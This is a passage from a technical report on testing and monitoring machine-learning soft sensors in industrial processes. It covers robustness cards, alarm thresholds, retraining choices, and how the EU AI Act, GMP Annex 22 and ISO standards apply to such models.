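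The results appear in a table and ideally also in a radar plot, which has one axis per scenario and joins the scores into a polygon. Radar plots make it easy to compare versions of a model, but the area of the polygon depends on the order of the axes. For example, if four scenarios have scores of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, the area is 0.72 when the two high scores are next to each other and 0.40 when high and low scores alternate. Engineers should therefore keep the order fixed and use the table for decisions.

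### Setting a monitoring trigger

In the December 2025 version, the weakest scenarios inform the monitoring plan, but no step turns a stress-test result into an alarm threshold. One way to set such a threshold is to work backwards from the largest acceptable error.

In the artificial process, an offset of size δ in sensor a raises the squared error to 1 + 4δ². The same offset in sensor b raises it to 1 + δ², because the model gives b half the weight. If the plant can accept a squared error of 2, sensor a may be off by up to 0.5 standard deviations and sensor b by up to 1. Sensor c needs no limit, since the model does not use it.

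These limits determine how much data the monitor needs. Suppose it averages n independent readings from each sensor and raises an alarm when the average is more than three standard errors from normal. For an 80% chance of detecting an offset δ, it needs approximately

n = (3.84/δ)²

readings, or about 60 for sensor a and 15 for sensor b. If a sensor reports every minute with a lag-one correlation of 0.95, 60 independent readings correspond to about 2,340 actual ones, or 39 hours. If the plant cannot tolerate a wrong estimate for that long, it needs another safeguard, such as a second probe.

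Stress tests can help set a trigger for laboratory results too. A rule could require an inspection if at least 5 of 20 results fall outside their 90% intervals. If the results are independent, the chance of triggering an inspection is about 4% when the intervals cover 90% of results as intended, and 98% when sensor a is stuck and coverage is 54%. Collecting 20 results takes ten days at two results a day.

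The trigger is complete only when it includes an action and the person responsible for it. For sensor a, the action might be to compare the probe with a calibrated one before anyone retrains the model.

### The penicillin case study

Windmann and colleagues demonstrated the card on an LSTM network trained on the IndPenSim data to predict penicillin concentration. At IndPenSim's usual sampling interval of 12 minutes, the network's window covers 18 hours of readings and a six-hour forecast.

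The stress scenarios cover sensor noise, missing channels and simulated faults. The interactive card lets users compare each input's distribution in a scenario with its distribution in the training data, then check how the current and earlier versions of the model perform under that scenario. The software can also export the card as JSON so that other programs can read it.

Most of the work went into organising the data and defining the scenarios. Generating the metrics, plots and card was then relatively straightforward. Windmann and colleagues suggest adding this step to the software that retrains and installs models, so that a plant could get a new card for every version. They do not report how many hours any of this took, so a plant cannot use the case study to estimate how long its own evaluation would take.

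The paper does not discuss the soft sensor's error, coverage or weakest scenario. The case study therefore shows that the procedure can produce a card, but not whether the soft sensor is robust or whether the card led the researchers to a better model than ordinary testing would have.

The scenarios do not cover long periods of fouling, rare mechanical faults or disturbances in the feed from upstream equipment, all of which the card lists among its limitations. Fouling, the build-up of deposits on a probe or other surface, is a common cause of sensor drift. Some process faults would be easy to add because the last ten batches in the Goldrick dataset already contain them.

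### Testing the alarms along with the model

The December 2025 procedure measures error, interval quality and distance from the training data in every scenario, but not whether or how soon an alarm would have gone off. A joint test could add this. The version described here is a proposal with only partial precedents in published research.

Engineers can combine the three by replaying recorded data through the model and its monitors in time order, as if the plant were running. The software adds a fault at a chosen time, then records the model's error, the coverage and width of the prediction intervals, whether any alarm goes off, and how long that takes. Laboratory results reach the software only after their usual delay, because otherwise adaptive intervals would respond faster than they could in use.

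To show what such a test can reveal, we assume that the monitor in the artificial process receives 25 independent readings a day from each sensor and raises an alarm if the daily average is more than three standard errors (0.6) from its normal value. The alarm figures below cover only the faulty sensor.

| Added fault | Squared error | Coverage | Daily chance of alarm | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
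| None | 1 | 90% | 0.27% per sensor | 370 days |
| Sensor a reads 0.25 too high | 1.25 | 86% | 4% | 25 days |
| Sensor a reads 0.5 too high | 2 | 74% | 31% | 3 days |
| Sensor a reads 1 too high | 5 | 36% | 98% | 1 day |
| Sensor a gains noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 5 | 54% | 3% | 30 days |
| Sensor a sticks at its mean | 5 | 54% | 0% | Never |
| Unused sensor c reads 3 too high | 1 | 90% | Almost 100% | 1 day |

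The interval width is 3.29 throughout, so it gives no warning. If the largest acceptable squared error is 2, the monitor has two serious weaknesses. It takes a month on average to detect the noisy sensor and never detects the frozen one, although both raise the error as much as an offset of 1, which it usually detects on the first day. The alarm for sensor c is unnecessary for this model, though a technician may still want to repair the sensor.

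A second chart that tracks the daily variance would detect both faults that the first chart misses. With an upper limit that gives one false alarm in about 740 days, it would detect the noisy sensor in two to three days on average. A lower limit would flag the frozen sensor on the first full day, because its variance is zero. Engineers could then repeat the test to confirm that the new chart works and count its false alarms.

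Making the existing chart more sensitive would be less effective. With the limit at two standard errors, the average time to detect an offset of 0.5 would fall from about three days to one and a half. But each healthy sensor would raise a false alarm every 22 days on average, and the frozen sensor would still go unnoticed.

On real plant data, engineers also need to run the monitor on the same stretch of data without the added fault. An alarm that occurs at the same time in both runs is not evidence that the monitor found the fault. They should also start each fault at many different times. If the monitor catches a fault in all of 20 independent runs, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. Testing eight faults at five severities with 20 starting times would require 800 runs, but none of them requires retraining the model.

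### What partial tests have found

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) covers the alarm half of the proposed test. The researchers added disturbances to data from 12 meters and checked how well several forecasting models could detect them. Missing values were trivial to detect, and spikes and sudden drops were fairly easy. Stuck sensors, flat lines, delayed responses and distorted seasonal patterns were hard for every model to detect.

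Stuck sensors also harmed Chronos-2 more than any other fault on two of the four datasets in SensorFault-Bench. The two studies used different data and different versions of Chronos, so they do not prove that the same model would both suffer from a stuck sensor and fail to detect it, but they make stuck sensors a sensible first fault for a joint test. A simple check for repeated values may detect them better than a large forecasting model, unless the sensor normally holds one value for long periods.

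TimesFM, a foundation model from Google, had the lowest forecast error and the highest detection AUC, at 0.724 compared with 0.704 for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. However, LightGBM was slightly better on a detection measure that takes more account of false alarms, with 0.164 compared with 0.158 for TimesFM.

The second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is more informative than the AUC when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings are faulty, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 10% of the normal readings. It raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 7% of its alarms are real. The same detector looks quite good on a plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate, which is the basis of the AUC.

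*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* compares prediction error and alarms under the same sensor failures. The data come from tokamaks, ring-shaped fusion devices in which the hot plasma can suddenly become unstable (a disruption). When sensors failed shortly before a disruption, an LSTM network missed every one, but it detected them all when the software filled the missing readings with average values. Prediction error was higher with the filled-in values, so an engineer who looked only at the error could have rejected the method that restored the alarms.

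These alarms warn of a disruption in the plasma, whereas the proposed joint test mainly concerns alarms for a faulty sensor or an unreliable model. The result still shows why engineers need to measure both. The study also reports that sensor failures cluster just before disruptions, when good predictions matter most. If engineers start simulated faults only at random times, they may rarely test such moments, so they should also start some at critical stages, such as a change of product or the point in a fermentation when oxygen demand is highest.

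### How much does a completed card prove?

A joint test on recorded data has the same limits as other stress tests. For example, it does not capture control-loop effects or process changes. A simulator such as IndPenSim could help with both, but only as far as its equations match the plant.

The card also leaves important decisions to its users. Windmann and colleagues recommend setting acceptance thresholds in advance but do not supply any, since an error that one plant can tolerate may ruin a batch in another. This is reasonable, but it means two cards with the same scores can lead to opposite decisions. A supplier could also set lenient thresholds or leave out a difficult scenario, and a reader can spot this only if the supplier explains on the card how it chose the thresholds and scenarios.

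If engineers generate a card for each new version and keep the version with the best scores, they gradually fit the model to the scenario catalogue, and the scores improve more than the model's ability to handle other faults. Testing on a few scenarios that the developers never see would help reveal this gap.

The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown that models with good cards make fewer serious errors in service. The December 2025 paper's only case study uses a single simulated process. A plant with long records could do a first check without waiting for new data. Engineers could train several models on the first three years of records and complete a card for each, then compare the cards' rankings with the models' errors over the next two years. The five years of batch records that Gao and colleagues studied at Merck would be enough, although one production line would not settle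 the question for others.

Even an accurate card describes only the model, not the hardware, the user instructions or the full risk management of the surrounding system. Windmann and colleagues say that high-risk uses need a broader framework. A soft sensor can pass every scenario and still cause a bad batch if its estimate reaches the controller ten minutes late, or if operators do not know what to do when the interval suddenly widens.

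## What has monitoring achieved in running processes, and what should follow an alarm?

A trial in a working plant is the best evidence that monitoring helps, but it is hard to interpret because plants rarely change only one thing at a time. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a failure-prediction model that an organisation used in nine facilities. Over 24 months, recorded production-output efficiency rose from 78.38% to 90.23%. The paper does not attribute the improvement to the model, because maintenance schedules, operators' working methods and the production processes also changed, and there were no similar facilities without the model for comparison.

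### Seven months of sintering records

Recorded data allow fairer comparisons because every model can process the same readings. Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*, replayed about seven months of records from a Chinese sintering plant, which bakes fine iron ore into lumps. A laboratory measured five chemical properties of the product. Each of the 2,283 samples covered a two-hour production cycle. The researchers trained a neural network on the first 1,500 samples and let it update itself over the rest, about two months of production.

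The software compares readings from the last five cycles with readings from around the time of the last update. After a mild change, it retrains only the network's output layers. After a moderate change it also retrains some of the upper layers, and after a severe one the whole network. The newest laboratory results have not arrived when retraining starts, so the software fills the training set with older records from similar conditions. It also updates the output layers if the error remains high once the results arrive, which gives it some protection against changes that do not affect the inputs.

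The table compares the network with a transformer that was never updated. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average of the test period.

| Property | Updated network, R² | Transformer, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Total iron | −0.26 | −2.88 |
| Iron oxide (FeO) | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| Silica | 0.66 | −1.19 |
| Lime | 0.47 | −0.29 |
| Basicity | 0.21 | −2.93 |
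| Mean | 0.23 | −1.54 |

The updated network was the best of six models on all five properties, but only its silica and lime estimates were moderately good. Four of the five competitors never updated, so the comparison is little evidence of whether this way of updating is better than others. Comparing the network with its fixed version is more informative. Their errors were similar at first, but the fixed version's error rose as conditions changed, while the updated version usually recovered quickly. The researchers also filled occasional gaps by interpolating between the readings on either side, which a live system cannot do because the later reading has not arrived yet.

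Trat (2026), in *Robust Concept Drift Handling for Industrial Applications*, combined a group of drift detectors with a group of models. The method's errors were up to 43.85% lower than those of the comparison methods when predicting how long production steps would take, using data from a forging company, and up to 60.82% lower when predicting furniture delivery times. Neither task involved estimating a process value.

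### Maintaining penicillin soft sensors

The best-documented maintenance systems for soft sensors have run on simulated fermentations. Metcalfe and colleagues built one for an LSTM network that estimates penicillin concentration. When R² on the IndPenSim batches with process faults falls below a threshold, the system issues an alert that starts retraining. Another copy of the abstract, in the catalogue of a European research network, names the population stability index as the trigger instead. R² is more plausible, because the index rises when data drift, so a fall would indicate less drift. The difference matters in a plant because calculating R² requires laboratory results, while the index can be calculated from inputs alone.

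An R² threshold also depends on which part of a batch engineers examine:

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the true values

If the mean squared error is always 1, R² is 0.99 over a whole batch, in which the penicillin concentration has a variance of 100, but only 0.5 over the last few hours, when the variance is 2. Engineers should therefore calculate R² over the same stretch of every batch, or use the mean squared error instead.

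Metcalfe and two of the same colleagues later worked on STAMM, an open-source system for soft sensors whose reference measurements arrive hours or days late. Suarez, Astudillo and colleagues (2026), in *STAMM*, describe five components:

- a database for sensor readings and estimates
- software that sends new readings to the models
- a registry that stores the models
- a dashboard where staff can also enter reference measurements
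- a package of drift detectors

The package contains ten detectors, which compare current inputs with the data used to train each soft sensor. STAMM flags a model for maintenance but lets staff choose the repair. It saves every retrained model as a new version, so engineers can trace which one produced an estimate. Suarez and colleagues tested the system with seven soft sensors, written in two programming languages, on the IndPenSim simulation. The test shows that the components work together, but a simulation cannot show how quickly staff would respond or whether they would choose the right repair.

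Hong and Zhao (2026), in *A Unified Multi-Scale TCN Framework for Batch Manufacturing Soft Sensing and Monitoring*, used the same simulation to test a score that works with or without laboratory results. Their network estimates product quality and also reconstructs its own input readings. Until a laboratory result arrives, the score uses only the reconstruction error. Afterwards, it also includes the error of the quality estimate.

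### Five responses, from cheap to expensive

An alarm shows that something has changed but often not what, so it makes sense to start with responses that take little effort and are easy to reverse.

A technician can check a suspect sensor against a calibrated one, often within hours. This check should come before retraining, because errors in the sensor's readings can carry over into the new model.

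Meanwhile, the software can widen the prediction interval or withhold the estimate. If a controller uses the estimate, engineers must decide in advance how it will respond, for example by holding the last safe feed rate or handing control to an operator.

The plant can also use extra laboratory tests or a simpler model without the suspect sensor. In the artificial process from earlier sections, y = 2a + b + noise, a model that uses only b has a mean squared error of 5. If sensor a reads δ too high, the full model's error is 1 + 4δ². The simpler model is therefore better only when the offset exceeds 1 standard deviation.

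Recalibration adjusts the model's output or the width of its intervals without changing the model. If an unmeasured impurity raises y by 2 under all conditions, engineers can add the average error of recent laboratory results to each estimate. Sixteen independent results, collected over eight days at two a day, give this correction a standard error of 0.25.

Retraining is usually the slowest response to an alarm, although the computing may be quick. *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* (2026) describes an industrial system that takes between 1 hour 50 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes to train and test a model of a production line and then a controller based on it. Collecting enough new laboratory results can take weeks. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model continues to make predictions on changed data until its replacement is ready.

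| Failure | First response | Lasting repair | A harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty input sensor | Check the sensor; withhold the estimate if the fault is large | Repair the sensor | Retraining on the faulty readings |
| New operating condition | Widen or withhold; take extra samples | Retrain with data from the new condition | Correcting all estimates by the error seen in the new condition |
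| Changed process relation | Rely more on the laboratory | Recalibrate if the error is constant; otherwise retrain | Adjusting a sound sensor until the estimates look right |
| Faulty reference measurement | Repeat the analysis | Repair the laboratory method and correct the records | Retraining on the wrong results |
| Harmless input change | Confirm that the model is still accurate | Extend the monitor's reference data | Replacing a sound model |

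### Retraining on a faulty sensor

The artificial process shows how much harm the first mistake in the table can do. Suppose engineers have plenty of correct laboratory results but retrain the linear model only on data collected after the fault began. The table gives the mean squared error, which was 1 before the fault.

| Fault in sensor a | Old model, faulty sensor | New model, faulty sensor | New model, repaired sensor |
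|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 1 too high | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gains noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Sticks at its mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the offset, retraining appears to work perfectly, because the new model learns to subtract 2 from its estimates. When a technician later repairs the probe, the estimates become 2 too low. With the frozen sensor, the new model learns to ignore a and still ignores it after the repair. Repairing the sensor and keeping the old model would bring the error back to 1 in all three cases.

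Retraining can still be a reasonable stopgap if a replacement probe will take weeks to arrive, but engineers then need to switch back to the old model on the day of the repair.

The opposite mistake affects more than the model. If an impurity raises y by 2 and a technician adjusts sensor a to read 1 higher, the model's estimates match the laboratory results again, but every controller and alarm that uses sensor a now receives a false reading.

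### Testing a new model before release

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, designed a procedure to prevent such mistakes. Their software retrains the model only if a detector signals drift, enough true answers are available, and the current model has measurably deteriorated. If there are signs of drift but another condition is not met, it alerts a person. A new model must pass a two-stage trial before it fully replaces the old one, and the software returns to the old model if the new one fails. If the cause was corrupted data, the software blocks retraining until the data recover or a time limit expires.

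The researchers compared this procedure with six others on 13 data streams. They scored each by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for retraining, and the penalty for returning to the old model was 20%. When retraining lost no more points than a single wrong prediction, frequent retraining generally worked best, and skipping the trial improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher penalties, on four streams, the procedure beat three simpler policies: retraining after every drift signal, always retraining, and never responding. Each advantage held only within a limited range of penalties.

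The software returned to older models on the stream meant to show the danger of corrupted data, but the procedure still performed worse than methods that simply retrained. This is evidence against long safety checks when true values are plentiful, because a badly trained model can soon be replaced. In a plant with two laboratory results a day, a bad model could stay in use much longer. A trial would also be slow there, but engineers could run the old and new models in parallel, with only the old one controlling the process.

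Other systems test new models on past data. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that checks each facility weekly and can start retraining after poor performance, an equipment change or enough new data. It then compares several candidate models on recorded data, and only the best advances. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, also checks that the expected savings exceed the cost of retraining. It favours short periods of training data after a sudden change, to exclude outdated records, and longer ones when the change is gradual.

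### Where should the laboratory measure?

Samples taken at regular times give a fair estimate of a model's average error, but may include few from unusual operating conditions. Engineers can instead take more samples where they suspect a problem. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) combine this with a search of neglected conditions.

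For the targeted samples, the software picks past measurements with a probability proportional to their squared error, then requests new ones under similar conditions. If three past errors were 1, 1 and 3, the third has a 9 in 11 chance of being picked. For the search, the software divides the possible inputs into cells and proposes cells at random. It accepts a proposed cell with probability

p = min(1, Δt / min(t, G))

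where Δt is the number of steps since the last measurement in that cell, t is the current step and G is the number of cells. With 100 cells, after at least 100 steps, the software accepts a cell it has not measured for 50 steps half of the time. A control chart then tracks either the largest errors or the variance of the errors.

In tests on four mathematical functions with two to eight inputs, the method took 20 measurements per step. The true relation between inputs and output shifted in only 1% of the input space. For sudden changes, the method shortened the average delay before an alarm by 38.62% compared with random sampling, at the same false-alarm rate.

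The delays were still long for an industrial plant. On the two-input function, with a fifth of the measurements used for the search, detecting a shift of three times the noise's standard deviation took 18 steps on average. That is about 360 measurements, or six months at two a day. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation took 120 steps, more than half the 200 steps between false alarms.

A second test compared British electricity prices in 2020, a stable year, with those in 2022, during the energy crisis. The model predicted the price from the time of day and the share of solar power. The adaptive method used only 8 of the 48 half-hourly prices each day, but it signalled changes in March and August, much like a chart that used all 48. Random sampling detected only the August change. The adaptive samples also showed that prices differed most from the old pattern between about 16:00 and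 17:00.

Plant operators have less freedom to choose their samples, because they cannot put a fermenter into an unusual state just to test a soft sensor. If the samples do not spoil in storage, technicians can collect and store them regularly, then send those from suspicious periods to the laboratory first.

Targeting unusual conditions for sampling also distorts averages. If a model's mean squared error is 9 in a condition that occurs 2% of the time and 1 otherwise, the true average is 1.16. But if engineers take ten regular samples and ten from the unusual condition, the simple average will be about 5. They should calculate overall error and coverage from the regular samples alone, or weight each result by how often its condition occurs.

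### Choosing an alarm threshold by cost

Control chart thresholds often give one false alarm in every 200 to 370 checks, but a plant can choose a threshold based on its costs instead. Suppose a monitor checks a sensor's daily average. The sensor develops one fault a year, which typically shifts that average by 2.5 standard errors. Each false alarm costs 500 dollars for a technician's visit, and each day a fault goes undetected costs 2,000 dollars in poor product.

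| Threshold (standard errors) | False alarms a year | Average days to detect a fault | Yearly cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.6 | 1.4 | 11,200 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 7,000 |
| 3.5 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 12,700 |

The second row, for example, costs 4.5 × 500 + 2 × 2,000, or about 6,300 dollars. The cheapest threshold gives a false alarm about every 80 days. If an undetected day cost only 500 dollars, a threshold of 3 would be cheapest, at about 2,100 dollars a year. The calculation assumes that daily averages are independent and that staff respond to every alarm. Frequent false alarms may make staff slower to respond, which would favour a higher threshold.

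A trigger for retraining needs the same care. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining a soft sensor when a monitoring measure exceeds its threshold in several consecutive windows, or when performance falls by a set percentage. de Menezes Rebello and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, a process that separates gases, add up small losses so that retraining can begin before the plant violates a limit:

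I = Σ max(0, (r − y)/r)

Here y is a measure such as product purity in each cycle, and r is its reference value. If purity stays 1% below the reference and the threshold is 0.05, retraining starts after five cycles. However, because the sum never falls, random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2% around an unchanged purity would also trigger retraining after about 63 cycles. Subtracting a small allowance in each cycle, as in a CUSUM chart, would prevent most of these unnecessary updates.

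For failure prediction, a trigger based on accuracy may come too late. *Towards Industry 5.0* points out that the drop in accuracy becomes visible only after a machine has stopped, and argues for using operators' knowledge as well. An operator who reports a new tool or a different raw material can prompt a check before any error appears.

### Should models update automatically and often?

Frequent updates can make a neural network less accurate under conditions that it once handled well. If a plant trains the network only on its latest 100 laboratory results, at two a day, the data cover 50 days, so by the end of summer they include no winter examples.

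Updating also removes the fixed baseline that engineers need to notice slow changes. Suppose sensor a drifts upwards by 0.1 a month and the plant retrains the model every month. Each new version corrects for most of the drift, so the measured error stays low and nobody checks the sensor. When a technician replaces it after a year, the estimates are suddenly about 2.4 too low. Stress-test results and alarm thresholds from the old version may also not apply to the new one, and a regulated plant may have to validate each new version before using it.

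The best guidance on what to do after an alarm comes from Gao and colleagues' study of chemical batches, in which retraining every five batches worked best for both sudden and gradual changes. It removed most of the very large errors and reduced the number of mediocre predictions by about 25 to 30% after sudden shifts and by 10 to 15% during gradual drift. Choosing new model settings at each update made little difference, so a plant could keep the settings fixed and refit the model on new data, which leaves less to review each time.

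Engineers can reduce the other risks by including old records from every season in each training set and keeping the original model running in the background. If the original's error grows while the updated model stays accurate, they know something has changed and can look for the cause. Software can also choose when to update the model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that software which learned when to update did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, even when true answers arrived late.

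Frequent retraining is therefore easiest to justify when every batch gets a reliable reference measurement, as in the data from Gao and colleagues. When a soft sensor has few laboratory results, it is usually safer to recalibrate its output routinely and retrain the model only after engineers have checked the sensors and the laboratory.

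## What do laws and standards ask for?

Most plants can choose their own tests and alarm thresholds, but stricter rules can apply where a model's failure could hurt people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to test them, document the results and keep monitoring them in use. The provider is usually the supplier, but a plant that builds a model for its own use is also a provider.

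### When is an industrial model high-risk?

Article 6 of the Act classifies a system either by the product it belongs to or by its use.

Annex I lists EU laws on products such as pressure equipment, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

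Annex III lists eight areas of use, which INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems (Article 6(2))* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

In the December 2025 version of their card paper, Windmann and colleagues say a pharmaceutical soft sensor is "very likely" high-risk if it informs manufacturing decisions, batch release or dosing. They cite Article 6 and Annex III, but the legal text does not support this. None of the eight areas in Annex III covers the manufacture of medicines. Critical infrastructure comes closest, but that area covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices but not those on medicines.

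A soft sensor in a medicines plant could still be high-risk because of the equipment it works with. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. A model with no safety purpose can also qualify if its failure would be dangerous. Under the draft, software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a soft sensor meant to raise a reactor's yield could qualify if a wrong estimate could make the vessel burst.

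The guidelines count drift, late outputs and false alarms as possible malfunctions. They exclude failures that cause only financial loss. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to some typical models.

| Model | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soft sensor that only estimates penicillin | Probably not | Neither annex covers medicines manufacture |
| Model that predicts runaway pressure and shuts down a vessel | Yes, if the vessel's law requires outside assessment | It protects people from the equipment |
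| Model that schedules tool changes to save money | Probably not | A failure costs only money |
| Model that detects wear in a machine part that could injure someone | Yes, if the machine's law requires outside assessment | It prevents injuries |
| Wind-power forecast for electricity trading | Probably not | It is not a safety component |
| Model that monitors water pressure to protect a public supply | Probably | Annex III covers safety components in water supply |

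The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published this draft before the EU amended the Act. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready.

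| Reason a system is high-risk | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Its use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Its product (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also narrow the term "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This makes it even less likely that an ordinary soft sensor is high-risk. It is less clear whether the term covers a model whose failure could wreck equipment but not injure anyone, because the general definition mentions property but the new exception does not.

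Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A supplier of failure-prediction software that protects machine operators can therefore expect similar duties under that law.

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendments do not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. Under Article 43, systems that continue to learn in use do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. A provider that expects to retrain a model therefore has good reason to describe the schedule and limits in advance.

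### Which duties can the three methods help with?

The Act's main technical duties are in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 72 covers monitoring after sale. Drift monitoring, prediction intervals and stress tests help show that most of these requirements are met, but meeting them all takes other work too.

| Duty | Evidence from the three methods | What else the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Stress tests against limits set in advance | An analysis of hazards, foreseeable misuse and protective measures |
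| Data (Article 10) | Checks for missing readings, drift and gaps in the operating domain | Records of how people collected and labelled the data, and checks for harmful bias |
| Documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Test methods and results | A description of the whole system, including its hardware |
| Logs (Article 12) | Alarms, estimates and intervals | Software that records events automatically |
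| Instructions (Article 13) | Error and coverage under each scenario | Guidance on installation, use and maintenance |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Warnings when an estimate may be unreliable | Trained staff who can override or stop the system |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Clean error, fault-time error and coverage | Backup plans and protection against cyberattacks |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Drift alarms, measured error and coverage | A plan for collecting and analysing data from customers |

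Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The Act leaves the choice of numbers to the provider, who could meet the wording with a rule such as "the squared error must stay below 2 in at least 95% of batches with a faulty probe".

The European Commission's *Article 15* is equally open to interpretation. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. They must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article specifies none.

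Article 15 also covers systems that learn in use and whose biased outputs may influence their later inputs. For example, a soft sensor might read too high, causing a controller to cut the feed, and engineers might then retrain the model on data from the underfed batch. A stress test on recorded data cannot reproduce this loop, so the provider would need a simulator or a closely supervised trial.

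Monitoring after sale can be difficult for an outside supplier, which may receive sensor readings automatically while laboratory results stay with the customer. As the artificial process showed, a change in the relation between inputs and output cannot be detected from the inputs alone. A contract that gives the supplier only sensor data would therefore leave a serious gap in its monitoring plan. The EU has dropped the idea of a compulsory template for these plans, but the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

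Article 19 also requires providers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. A plant trying to trace a probe that drifted for a year would need to keep them longer.

Windmann and colleagues link the card's fields to Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 15, but not to Articles 12, 14 or 72. Anyone who completes the card therefore still needs separate logs, oversight arrangements and a monitoring plan. For the field on limitations, they cite Annex IX, which concerns the registration of real-world tests. They probably meant Annex IV, which covers technical documentation.

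### Rules for making medicines

A penicillin soft sensor may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties but still face strict rules. Medicines manufacturers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and regulators are preparing a new GMP annex on AI, Annex 22. A draft was open for consultation from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), which expected a final document by the end of 2026. In July 2026, the software supplier Scilife reported that the annex was still a draft and that the target for sending a final text to the Commission was the last quarter of the year.

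The draft requires much of the same evidence as the robustness card. Test data must represent the full range of intended use, including rare variations, and developers must keep them separate from the data used to build the model. Once the model is in use, the manufacturer must monitor its performance and check whether inputs are drifting away from the conditions it was tested for. Where appropriate, the software should also log a confidence score for each prediction and mark very uncertain results as undecided.

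For critical uses, the draft allows only fixed models that always return the same output for the same input. The draft excludes dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models from these uses, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 as part of reconsidering this position. Many respondents had asked for risk-based rules instead of a ban on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*.

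The draft would affect several methods described earlier:

- **Frequent retraining.** A plant could not let a critical model update itself. If engineers retrained it every five batches, as in the Merck study, they would have to test and approve a new version about every ten days.
- **Monte Carlo dropout.** Its random calculations can give different intervals for the same readings, unless the software fixes the random numbers.
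- **Adaptive conformal inference.** The model stays fixed, but the interval width changes after each laboratory result. An inspector might treat the whole system as adaptive.

Split conformal prediction with a fixed calibration set fits the draft more easily, but its intervals do not widen when the process changes. The plant would therefore depend more on drift alarms and laboratory checks.

### What do the technical standards specify?

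Standards could fill in the details that the laws leave open. In the EU, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has referenced in the Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following an international standard does not by itself create this presumption.

| Document | Status | Metrics | Scenarios | Thresholds |
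|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report, 2021 | Surveys possible methods | None fixed | None fixed |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard, 2023 | Types of property to prove | User defines the input range | User sets the limits |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, December 2025 | Several options | User lists and justifies the disturbances | User sets and justifies them in advance |
| DIN SPEC 92001-2 | German specification, 2020 | None fixed | None fixed | None fixed |
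| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Aviation guidance, 2024 | Applicant chooses them | Applicant defines the operating domain | Applicant proposes them |

The first part of the ISO/IEC series is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, on formal verification, helps engineers state precisely what they want to prove about a model, but they choose the input range and permitted error themselves.

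The third part is closest to the stress tests in this report. Under the ISO/IEC (2025) draft, developers must name the disturbances that the model should withstand, then test the model against them separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. The forecasting benchmarks of Windmann and colleagues do not include combined faults, so a plant would have to add them. The draft also requires engineers to collect representative data regularly after installation and check the model against the original thresholds.

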